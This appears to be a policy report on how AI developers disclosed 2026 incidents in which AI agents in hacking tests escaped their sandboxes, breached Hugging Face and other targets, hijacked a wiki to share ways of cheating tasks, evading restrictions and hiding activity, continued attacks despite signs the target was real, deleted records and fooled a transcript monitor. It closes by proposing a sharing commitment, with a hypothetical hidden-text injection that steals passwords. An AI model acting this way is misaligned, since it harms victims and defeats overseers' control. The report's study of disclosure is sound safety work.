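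Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed the attack three days after it ended. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that it did not know which model had powered the agents and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. The attacker had still not been publicly identified when Axios published *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) on 20 July.

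OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest account of what happened next. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI therefore learned partly from Hugging Face that it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlighted this exchange from a talk that OpenAI gave in August.

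Neither company could have made the connection so quickly alone. If they had compared technical details on 17 July, they might have made it three days earlier, provided Hugging Face had found the server's name by then. But OpenAI had no reason at that point to think its agents were involved.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published findings that it called preliminary, saying it was releasing them early to help people who defend computer systems. It added to them over the next five weeks. On 28 July it disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. At a security conference on 5 August it described how the agents had coordinated through an improvised message board. It did not disclose until the August report that staff had seen some of this behaviour in late May.

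Hugging Face had also needed practical help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial AI models its staff tried first refused, because the logs were full of real attack commands, so they ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own computers. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams wider access to its models, but Hugging Face had already contained the attack by then.

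### Three kinds of delay

A developer can be slow to notice a breach, to tell the people affected, or to tell the public. The table shows these delays separately for incidents with enough dates to calculate them. Where only the month is known, it gives a range.

| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | From then to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, from 11 July | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
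| Anthropic's first three breaches, from April | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days | 3 days |
| Anthropic's fourth breach, January | 6 to 8 months | At most 39 days | Unclear |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal, 18 June | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days | Unclear |

In every row of the table, the longest delay was the time the company took to notice the breach. A promise to share would not have shortened that delay directly, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. But OpenAI could have noticed the danger sooner, because several of its staff had seen parts of it. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to the same series of hacking tests and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal server,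 and took it offline. OpenAI resumed the tests two days later, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that weaknesses in how the company passed on early warnings contributed to the attack. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. An agreement to warn other developers would have achieved little in June if the warning did not reach the right people inside OpenAI.

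OpenAI did tell one outside company about part of the problem before the attack. On 6 July, a day after finding the damage to its server, it reported a flaw in the server's software to the maker, JFrog. Security specialists have a well-established custom of reporting flaws privately to the manufacturer so that it can fix them. There was no similar custom for telling anyone that a group of agents had found the flaw, exploited it and shared the method with one another.

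The delay in the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is harder to explain. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it traced the attack, but the Australian government did not hear until 84 days after the event, which was at least ten days, and perhaps forty, after OpenAI learned about the portal. Investigators may need time to establish what an agent did, and Hugging Face was easier to tell because it was already investigating. But a government agency cannot check its logs or protect its users until it knows that something happened. OpenAI drew criticism at an Australian hearing on 6 October.

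These figures cover only incidents that eventually became public. A breach that a company found but never disclosed would have the longest delay, yet it would not appear in the table.

### One disclosure led to others

OpenAI's disclosure led directly to the discovery of Anthropic's breaches. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began to review its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three breaches among 141,006 test runs. The two victims it could reach at first had not noticed the breaches. The earliest breach had gone undetected since April, so without OpenAI's announcement they might have remained unaware for much longer.

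Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing and urged other laboratories to search their records too. Meta disclosed its breach six days later, but the timing alone does not show that it was responding to Anthropic. In late August, a group of researchers outside the companies searched the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents and found the German wiki.

Anthropic found its fourth breach because METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, was about to check the company's first search, done in July. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic noticed a set that the July search had missed, which included the fourth breach, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and the company found no other case as serious. Like the July search, which used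 an AI agent, the wider search relied partly on the judgement of the same kind of system that was under investigation. But it did find all four known breaches again, which is some evidence that it worked.

Publishing details was useful even after the searches. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says OpenAI's account showed the company that it needed to strengthen the isolated environments where it tests models. Anthropic also built simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack to see whether its own models would behave the same way, and thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. An announcement that an agent had escaped, without further details, would have been enough to start a search but not to build a realistic simulation.

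### The Frontier Model Forum and earlier promises

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had signed an information-sharing agreement sixteen months before the attack. Neither OpenAI's first disclosure nor Anthropic's mentions the Forum. Members may have shared information through it confidentially, but Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its search. If OpenAI had privately warned the other members on 20 July, when it told Hugging Face, Anthropic would have gained only a day.

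A warning in late May could have helped much more. If OpenAI had then told the other members that agents were getting out of a test environment and contacting one another, Anthropic might have begun its search about eight weeks sooner and might have prevented one of its breaches, which took place in June. It is not certain, however, that OpenAI's leaders would have recognised the importance of what their staff saw, or that Anthropic would have acted on a report about an agent that had not yet harmed anyone.

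The first two disclosures do not cite any earlier promise to share either. OpenAI said it wanted to help defenders understand what had happened. The White House and Seoul commitments may still have had some influence, since people can act on a norm without mentioning it. But the commitments did not require companies to warn one another about an incident, so there was little in them to cite.

### The German wiki

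OpenAI was much slower to disclose an incident that nobody outside had noticed. On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki for programmers that spring (carried by NDTV as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*). The researchers who discovered the takeover counted more than 15,000 edits, in which agents exchanged ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks.

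OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the wiki had no connection with the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in the report on the attack. This explains why the August report left out the wiki, but not why OpenAI published nothing else about it. Four people also told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. The spokesperson said it was false that the legal team had discouraged investigation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

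The next day OpenAI confirmed the incident and conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand". OpenAI also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the episode had renewed questions about the company's transparency.

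OpenAI is right that there was no common standard, but in July it disclosed the Hugging Face attack within a day without one. That attack did more damage, and the company had already announced it and called the police, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part quiet for long. Editing a public wiki is much less serious, but the edits showed that agents were coordinating outside OpenAI's systems, something other developers could have looked for in their own records.

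Google also confirmed its breaches only after a press report. Anthropic's July disclosure is the best counterexample, because the victims had noticed nothing and no journalist had the story. But the Hugging Face attack had already made everyone alert to such breaches, and a company that stayed silent and was found out later would have looked much worse.

### How the explanations changed

The companies' first explanations were more favourable to them than their later ones. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. The August report shows that the alert of 19 July concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice that attack while it was happening.

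OpenAI still mainly explained the agents' behaviour as an attempt to find the answers to a very difficult test, some of whose tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI now says the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring, so this attack was probably easier to detect than an unfamiliar one would be.

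Anthropic revised its account more openly. In July it blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access. Anthropic concluded that the breaches were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real.

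By 9 September Anthropic thought that two forms of misalignment had contributed to the breaches: the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Its researchers reran parts of the tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5 usually continued its attack even when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. The newest model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic also disclosed in September that another model, Opus 4.7, had deleted a victim's records, which it had not mentioned in its July post.

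Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about what Claude had believed, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the breaches quickly. Early reports, like preprints, can be wrong, but the July post gave victims and other developers the information they needed most, which was that breaches had happened and that open internet connections had made them possible. The mistakes were about why the models had behaved as they did, and Anthropic could have left that question open until it had done the experiments.

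The companies were also slow to disclose that they had paused some of their work. Anthropic stopped the riskier parts of its training for several weeks after the July incidents, but announced this only on 31 August, when most of the training had resumed. OpenAI had announced a two-week pause earlier that month (Nolan 2026). A competitor deciding whether to pause its own training would have wanted to know at the time, partly because pausing puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals are pausing too.

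### Outside reviews and officials' criticism

Both companies brought in outside investigators, but on different terms. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June or the company's response after 19 July, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of both.

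Anthropic's agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the breaches and allowed employees to share confidential information with its investigators. It initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reported these terms together with the January breach. The terms would let METR examine whether anyone had missed earlier signs, which the limits on the OpenAI review did not allow.

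Some of the most detailed official criticism came from Greg Casar, a US congressman. He led a letter to Anthropic on 10 August and received a reply on 24 August. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called that reply "insufficient". He wrote that Anthropic had not released the logs, and had not told him how often its models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year or whether it had disclosed any such events to a government, an affected party or the public. He also asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and pointed out that nothing suggested Anthropic would have found the breaches without OpenAI's disclosure.

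Among other questions, Casar asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents. A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth. It had found the transcripts missed by its first search in August, but its 31 August post mentioned only the three incidents from July. It may still have been checking what the transcripts contained, but saying that the first search had been incomplete would have given Casar and the public a more accurate picture.

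Casar also objected that nobody outside the company could test its claim that the safeguards on its commercial models would have prevented the breaches. The September assessment partly answered him by including the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack and the results of the reruns. It reported that the safeguards on one commercial model would have blocked the three July breaches, but that a new monitor, designed to review transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

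Since the breaches, OpenAI has been writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, who may stop a test and who decides about notifying affected parties "where appropriate". If its staff cannot show within 30 minutes of a severe alert that the alert is false, they are to pause the activity. Anthropic plans to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it will report and when.

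## What a sharing commitment among AI developers would need

OpenAI and Anthropic are each writing their own incident-reporting rules and can change them at any time. Developers would find it harder to quietly abandon a joint commitment. Earlier promises by funders, journals and AI companies give some idea of what such a commitment would need to contain.

### How the earlier promises compare

| Promise | Who could carry it out | Cost to them | Who received the information | Clear trigger? | Who checked | How far they kept it |
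|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free access to COVID-19 papers (2020) | Publishers | Modest, mostly temporary | Everyone | Yes, though with no end date | Readers, some publishers | Largely; about 90% of papers were free |
| Manuscripts sent to WHO (2020) | Journals | Some staff time | WHO | Yes, submission to a journal | Nobody in public | Several publishers did, until WHO had too many |
| Preprints before publication (2020) | Researchers | Some effort, small risk of losing credit | Everyone | Yes, journal publication | Some publishers, few funders | Mostly not; 5% to 20% of papers |
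| Interim and final data (2020) | Researchers | Much effort, risk to credit and patients' privacy | Researchers, health agencies, WHO | No | Almost nobody | Mostly not, apart from virus genomes |
| Grant conditions that require sharing (2016) | Funders | Staff time | Health agencies, researchers | Funders disagreed | Nobody | Partly; several had no such rule in late 2018 |
| Information sharing among AI companies (2023) | The companies | Low for joining a forum, possibly high for sharing | Companies, governments | No | Outside researchers, from public documents | All 16 joined a forum; 9 showed that they shared with other companies |
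| Frontier Model Forum agreement (2025) | Six developers | Depends on what they share | Members only | None published | Not public | Members report some sharing, but not how much |

Publishers kept the promise they could carry out themselves at a modest, mostly temporary cost, but the promises that depended on thousands of researchers mostly failed. Chiarelli and colleagues give much the same explanation, but add that funders might have been well placed to deliver preprints and data.

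Several funders failed to add the grant condition they had promised, even though they write their own conditions, so control alone doesn't explain which promises were kept. Visibility may also matter, because readers noticed paywalls but hardly anyone outside a funder reads its grant conditions.

Virus genomes were an exception, since thousands of researchers shared them, as geneticists had long done. Journals that required open data also got much more of it. So a pledge that depends on other people sharing data can work if the signer makes sharing a condition of something those people want.

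Signers seem most likely to keep a promise when the promised action is within their control, they lose little by taking it, and others would notice if they did nothing. This is only a reasonable guess, because it is based on seven cases, five of them from the same group of funders and journals.

An AI developer has as much control over its incident reports as a publisher has over its paywall. But a publisher can restore its paywall when the emergency ends, while a developer can't take back a report, which can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Outsiders also can't see incidents that a company keeps quiet. A useful commitment would therefore have to reduce the risks of reporting and make unreported incidents easier to detect.

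### The case for promising in advance

The argument for an advance commitment by AI developers has four premises:

1. A crisis will produce information that other developers need.
2. The developer that has the information would otherwise withhold it or release it too late.
3. A promise made beforehand would change that.
4. The other developers could use the information in time.

The commitment would achieve little if any of these were false.

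### Do other developers need the information?

Some flaws affect many models at once. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these universal flaws. In 2023, for example, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety identified a class of attacks that worked on a broad range of language models. This is not surprising, since developers train their models in similar ways and partly on the same public text. Researchers have repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report flaws that involved several developers.

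The best objection to a sharing commitment is that many incidents arise from conditions specific to the systems involved. The attack on Hugging Face depended on how OpenAI had set up its tests and on a weakness in one server's software. Even a good test may not transfer, since some of the 66 experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) said that a company cannot always easily run another company's test on its own model.

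But a rival may need very little information. In July 2026, Anthropic needed only a reason to look, not OpenAI's tests, to find its own breaches. The objection is still a good argument for limiting the commitment to events that could plausibly happen at other companies, since developers would soon stop reading warnings about one company's misconfigured server.

### Would they withhold it?

Longpre and colleagues examined 12 systems through which people can report problems with AI, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that organisations do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so whoever finds a universal flaw has to tell each developer separately. Yet their comparison lists 8 of the 12 systems as having some coordination with other organisations, so passing reports on is at least possible at most of them. The survey covers reports from outsiders, so it is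 only indirect evidence about flaws that a company's own staff discover.

In interviews, O'Brien and colleagues found several reasons why companies withhold information. Companies fear that a leak will expose trade secrets or damage their reputation, and they are unsure whether competition law lets them share test results with one another. The US government also had no obvious office for them to report to. The interviews predate the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which should have eased some of the worry about competition law.

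Commercial rivalry also gives AI developers a reason to withhold information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies racing to build the most capable AI. Each company keeps the whole advantage of being early but counts only its own share of the danger that the race creates for everyone. In the main calculation, the prize for winning accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and a coordinated pace. That figure is the average of two methods, which give 39% and over 90%. The model is about speed, not disclosure, but a company deciding whether to report a flaw is in a similar position because it bears all the harm from reporting while its rivals get most of the benefit.

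The premise that companies withhold information by default is too strong. Companies disclosed a good deal in 2026 without having promised to, including breaches that the victims had not noticed. But OpenAI was much slower to disclose the German wiki and Medicare portal incidents, and it did not warn other developers in May. The evidence supports the weaker claim that companies disclose late when nobody outside is asking, which is enough to make a commitment worthwhile.

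### Would a promise change anything?

A sceptic would say companies promise only what they were going to do anyway. Most signatories surveyed about the 2020 statement said it matched their existing practice, and Chiarelli and colleagues note that signing was also good publicity. AI companies that signed the White House commitments may have had similar reasons.

The best reply is that a company can have good reason to promise something in advance that it would not choose to do later. Suppose that six developers are equally likely to have the next serious incident. Reporting it would cost the developer concerned 30, in lost customers and embarrassment, and save each of the other five 10. (The numbers are invented.) Once the incident has happened, the developer loses 30 by reporting and gains nothing, so it stays silent. Before the incident, each of the six has a one-in-six chance of paying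 30 and a five-in-six chance of saving 10:

(5/6 × 10) − (1/6 × 30) = 8.3 − 5 = +3.3

All six should therefore be willing to sign before an incident. Afterward they can no longer reach this agreement, because everyone knows which of them will lose by it.

The result depends on the developers being about equally likely to have the incident. A developer gains from signing only if its own chance is below 25%, where 30 × 0.25 = 10 × 0.75. A company that runs the riskiest tests on the most capable models might put its chance at 50%, and would then expect to lose 10 by signing. This is a serious problem because the other developers need that company's reports most. They could make signing more attractive by promising to test its findings on their own models and send back the results. If that isn't enough, only a law would make it join.

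In the same calculation, a developer that has signed still saves 30 by breaking its promise when the incident comes. The agreement therefore needs a way to detect broken promises and a penalty for them.

Even a promise to do what a company already intends can save time, as Wellcome's earlier statements did for it in January 2020. Developers that have already agreed on a form, a secure channel and a list of contacts could send a warning in hours, while their lawyers might otherwise need a week to agree on how to send it.

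### The Cyber Threat Alliance

In at least one related field, cybersecurity, competing companies have accepted a duty to share information. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit, lets security companies exchange information about attacks. Its members include Sophos, SonicWall, Trellix and VMware, according to Dark Reading's *Cyber Threat Alliance Extends Membership to 6+ Leading Cybersecurity Companies*. All members must connect to the alliance's platform and share a minimum amount of information, according to a profile by ISAO.

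The alliance measures contributions with a points system, which Computerworld described in an early form. A program awards five points for each new "observable", meaning a technical trace of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server, and ten more for each piece of context, such as how the attacker used the server. A new observable with three pieces of context therefore earns 35 points, as many as seven without context. This rewards members for explaining what they send, and they cannot meet the requirement by sending what everyone already has. Members keep their own copies of the database, which update every five minutes by default.

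It is less clear what the rules have achieved. The Cyber Threat Alliance (2025) says that members often see one another's research 24 to 72 hours before the public does. That would be useful, but the claim comes from a recruitment post. There seems to be no independent estimate of how many attacks the sharing has prevented, or of how much members would share without the required minimum. The alliance does show that competitors will join a group with a compulsory contribution, although companies that disliked the rule could stay out.

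AI developers could not copy the security companies' points system exactly. Security companies mostly report what criminals have done to other people, which does little harm to their own reputations. They also see new attacks all the time, whereas a careful AI developer might go a year without a serious incident. If that developer still had to earn points, it would probably send trivial reports.

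A better minimum for AI developers would be to require members to answer each other's warnings. Whenever one member sent a warning, the others would have to check their own models and reply within a fixed time, even if they found nothing. Even members with no incidents of their own could meet this requirement, and the developer that sent the warning would get the others' findings in return. The replies would also show whether anyone was using the warnings.

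### Could they use it in time?

Information about attacks often arrives faster than people can respond to it. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* contrasts the alliance with Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which companies in one industry, such as banking, exchange warnings. A member of an ISAC has to decide whether a warning applies to its network, then choose and carry out a response, which takes many organisations days to weeks, if it happens at all. Security vendors can send a new defence to their customers' products automatically. This difference is real, though Palo Alto Networks has an interest in the comparison as a founding member of the alliance.

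If a flawed model runs on the developer's own servers, one new filter protects every customer at once, but engineers first have to work out what to filter. They may need months to remove the flaw itself by retraining. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people have copies that the developer cannot change.

This is the best objection to the premise, and it has no complete answer for models whose weights have been published. With other models, a developer can act before it has a full fix. O'Brien and colleagues list measures such as limiting who can use the model and for what, pausing its development, or withdrawing it. In a hypothetical case they use to show the value of early warning, a developer discovers during training that its model is unusually good at breaking into critical infrastructure, and reports this to the government.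 Federal agencies use the model to find and repair weaknesses over the following year, and when a hostile state develops a similar model, its attacks have little effect. Everything goes well in this scenario, but it shows that the government and other companies can use a warning even if the model that prompted it never changes.

The other danger is that recipients get too many reports, as WHO did in 2020. O'Brien and colleagues expected an American reporting office to receive between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, and proposed giving it 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million. Even 1,000 a year is only about four per working day. But their estimate dates from 2024, before companies ran large numbers of agents. A single search for breaches by Anthropic in 2026 flagged millions of transcripts. The number of reports would depend almost entirely on how serious an event had to be before developers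 reported it.

### Competition law and liability

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that sharing incident reports probably raises no serious problem, and that most safety cooperation would probably survive a challenge. But a company facing intense competition may be unwilling to take even a small risk of an investigation.

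The antitrust risk depends partly on how the developers write the agreement. Felstead discusses Alaga and Schuett's proposal for coordinated pausing, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it, and other developers would be told and pause similar work. If the companies signed a contract to do this, a court might treat it as an agreement to restrict output, which is usually illegal in itself. There is little risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and none if a law requires the pause. A sharing commitment should therefore require developers to report and check, but let each choose its own response. It should also exclude prices and release dates, since rivals could use these to coordinate.

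Felstead also describes a 1993 American law that already protects some joint research. It guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason, and companies that notify the authorities can limit any damages they owe to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. The law covers the exchange of research information, but the guarantee applies to companies making or carrying out a contract. A press statement like Wellcome's might not qualify, so AI developers have a practical reason to sign a contract.

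Opinions differ on how much more legal protection AI developers need. In 2014 the US competition authorities announced that sharing information about cyber threats would not normally raise competition concerns. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar announcement for AI, but warn that the capabilities of a rival's model may be commercially sensitive in a way that a criminal's server address is not. *AI Integrity* (2026) goes further, proposing an ISAC for AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies, with an explicit legal exemption for sharing attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. It criticises the Frontier Model Forum's agreement for having neither government participation nor this kind of protection. The White House accord could face the same legal uncertainty because its signatories meet to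 set standards, a point for which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites the law firm Crowell & Moring.

An announcement by the authorities would be enough for a narrow agreement on reporting flaws. A broad exemption is riskier because companies could use safety meetings as cover for slowing competition. Developers would also need legal advice for the other countries where they do business.

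Liability is a harder problem than competition law. A developer that reports a flaw creates a dated record that it knew about the flaw. A customer who is later harmed could use that record in court, and a regulator could use it to impose a fine. O'Brien and colleagues want the government to ensure that companies do not risk penalties by sharing test results, and to exempt trade secrets in the reports from freedom-of-information requests.

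If such protection were too broad, a careless company could escape responsibility just by reporting a flaw. The law could instead bar anyone from using the report as evidence against the company that sent it, while still letting victims sue over the harm and prove their case from other records. A company that reported a flaw would then be no worse off in court than one that kept quiet, although it might still expect to lose.

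### An example: a flaw that several models share

Suppose engineers at a developer called Alder discover a flaw in the company's agent. When the agent reads a web page that contains a certain passage of hidden text, it ignores its user's instructions and sends the user's stored passwords to a stranger. The engineers try the passage on two models that other companies have published, and it works on both, so the agents that Alder's rivals sell probably have the same flaw.

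Without a commitment, Alder has good commercial reasons to repair its own agent and say nothing. Doing so would avoid bad publicity and make its product safer than its rivals'. The table shows what an advance commitment might require of Alder and how far each clause would change those reasons.

| Clause | What Alder must do or accept | Reason for silence it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
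| Trigger | Report any flaw that its staff have reproduced and that could cause serious harm, unless tests show that other models do not share it | Doubt about whether the flaw is serious or relevant enough | Staff may prefer not to investigate |
| Minimum contents | Say which models fail, what the flaw allows, how to test for it and what helps; leave out training methods and product plans | Fear of giving away trade secrets | Rivals learn where Alder's agent was weak |
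| Deadline | Send a warning within 24 hours and the test within 72 | The excuse that the repair should come first | Staff may be slow to confirm the flaw |
| Recipient | Tell named security staff at each signatory, and a coordinator | Not knowing whom to tell | A recipient may leak the details |
| Legal protection | Nobody may use the report itself against Alder | Fear that the report will become evidence | Victims can still sue over the harm |
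| Audit | Let an auditor compare its internal records with its reports | The hope that nobody will find out | Events that staff never recorded |

#### The trigger

A vague trigger would make the other clauses useless. OpenAI made a kind of advance commitment in its charter, promising to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares its values and comes close to building human-level AI first. The charter suggests only that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead points out that it does not define a suitable project or what counts as close. Without those definitions, nobody can say when OpenAI would have to act.

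For Alder, "serious" is the hardest word to define. O'Brien and colleagues note that one person might use "high" to mean a danger that could kill ten people, and another to mean one that could kill a thousand. They recommend a scale that cybersecurity agencies already use, which sorts problems by how the recipient should respond, such as by keeping watch or acting at once. Under the commitment, Alder would have to report anything in the most urgent class. The signatories could agree on examples beforehand, and stolen passwords would surely be one.

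Putting the burden of proof on Alder also matters, because if it had to report only flaws it knew its rivals shared, it could avoid the duty by never trying the passage on their models.

A trigger based on reproducible flaws would still have missed the most useful warning of 2026. In late May, OpenAI staff saw that an agent had escaped, but it had done no harm yet and no one had reproduced a flaw. The signatories would need a second trigger for any agent that leaves the environment where it is supposed to work. This would lead to more reports, including some of harmless incidents.

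#### Contents and deadline

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem, they need to know the exact version of the model and how the user reached it, for instance through a website or another company's product. Most existing reporting forms ask for the model's name but not these details. The forms range from 7 to 53 questions. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, has only six compulsory fields and adds questions depending on the answers. It can send one report to several developers at once. They designed it for outside researchers and users, but Alder's engineers could use the same format.

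O'Brien and colleagues would leave the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning methods out of every report. Alder's rivals don't need any of this information to find out whether the hidden passage works on their own agents.

The other companies do need the passage itself, but anyone who obtained it could put it on a web page and collect passwords. Alder could therefore send its report in two stages. It would first warn the others that hidden text can make agents give away passwords, and advise them to stop their agents from sending stored passwords without the user's approval. It would then send the passage through a secure channel to a few named people. Some findings, such as a method of getting a model to design a pathogen, are too dangerous to share even this way. For those, Alder could give the test only to the coordinator, who would run it on the other companies'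 models.

Short deadlines have precedents. O'Brien and colleagues cite an American law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, and guidelines that give federal agencies one hour. A day is enough for Alder to write a short warning, and it would have two more days to prepare the test. A second deadline could discourage Alder from delaying confirmation of a flaw. Alder would have to send whatever it knew within a week of a staff member first recording the problem, even if it had not finished checking. The other signatories would have a week to reply after receiving the test.

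#### Recipients

O'Brien and colleagues propose sending reports to a coordinator inside the US government, which would pass them on to the agencies and companies able to respond. The coordinator could hold classified information and bring in agencies that companies cannot call on. O'Brien and colleagues prefer this to an ISAC for AI, partly because an ISAC might receive so many reports about minor risks that it would be slow to notice the urgent ones. They would accept a private coordinator if Congress does not create a public one.

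For a flaw like Alder's, reports should go directly to the other developers, with a copy to the coordinator. Sending them through a government office first would add a step, and its staff could not repair anyone's agent. The coordinator could still follow up unanswered warnings and decide what to tell the public. It could also hide the reporting company's name, although with only six members, the others might well guess it.

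#### Legal protection

The signatories can agree not to sue one another over a report, not to quote it in advertising and not to use it to build a competing product, but they cannot bind a regulator or an injured customer. Until a legislature protects the reports, Alder's lawyers will have reason to keep them as short as the commitment allows.

#### Audit and penalties

Chiarelli and colleagues proposed indicators for signatories to use in auditing themselves, and think an audit framework might have led to more preprints and data sharing in 2020. Self-auditing would be too weak for AI developers, because the cases of most interest are those a company has chosen not to report. An outside auditor would need to see the company's internal records.

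A rough calculation shows why the auditor should read every record instead of a sample. Suppose Alder's staff record 50 serious problems in a year, and the auditor picks 10 at random and checks whether Alder reported those that qualified. If Alder hid one, the auditor has a 20% chance of finding it. (If it hid five, the chance of finding at least one is about 69%.) With the cost of 30 from the earlier example, Alder would gain by hiding a single flaw unless the penalty were above 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150. If the auditor read all 50 records, which is a small job, any penalty above 30 would be enough.

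The penalty for breaking the commitment should be financial. The Cyber Threat Alliance can exclude a company that does not contribute, but if AI developers stopped sending warnings to a member that broke the rules, that member's customers would be in more danger. Each signatory could pay a deposit when it joins and lose it if the auditor finds that it hid a flaw.

The auditor should publish how many reports each company sent, how long it took to send them, and how many incoming warnings it answered on time. These figures would not reveal any flaw. Information should count only if the company has not already made it public, because otherwise a developer could satisfy the auditor by resending published material. Wang and colleagues used the same standard when they scored the White House commitments.

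Auditors cannot find events that nobody wrote down. The signatories would have to rely on employees to report those, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend legal protection for staff who report a danger to the government against their employer's wishes.

Even with all these clauses in place, Alder would suffer some embarrassment and lose the advantage of having the only safe agent. No agreement can prevent that. But its managers would know that the auditor would probably find out if they stayed silent, and that their rivals had accepted the same duty.

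### Applying the 2022 recommendations

Chiarelli and colleagues ended their evaluation with six recommendations for future statements, which Wellcome repeats in *Investigating the effects of open sharing commitments*. Alder's clauses already follow three of them: set stronger expectations, monitor the results, and spell out what each kind of signatory must do. Setting stronger expectations means, for example, writing "must report within 24 hours" where the White House commitments had "work toward". Evaluators inside a company would need their own clauses, as would cloud providers that run other companies' models, because neither can do everything a developer can.

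They also recommend that signatories learn from one another. The 2020 statement gave them no formal way to do this, so each publisher designed its own procedures. AI developers could hold a practice exercise twice a year, in which one sends a harmless test report and the others must respond before the deadline. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest crisis simulations. An exercise would show whether the contact list was still correct and whether a warning reached someone with the power to stop a test. Inside OpenAI, no warning reached such a person before the Hugging Face attack.

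The fifth recommendation is to consider the commitment's long-term effect on policy. Temporary free access during the pandemic may have replaced permanent open access at some journals. AI companies could similarly cite a voluntary commitment to argue against compulsory reporting, and losing a law that covers every company would outweigh the benefit of sharing warnings among six. The signatories could reduce this risk by writing into the contract that any stricter law takes precedence, and by publishing the auditor's figures, which legislators could use to decide whether such a law is needed.

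Finally, Chiarelli and colleagues ask organisers to consider poorer countries, which benefited less from open sharing in the pandemic. The nearest equivalents in AI are small developers, and hospitals and governments that use models they didn't build. These organisations may notice a flaw first, but they have few staff to deal with it. They should be able to report flaws without paying a deposit or submitting to an audit, and should get practical help in return.

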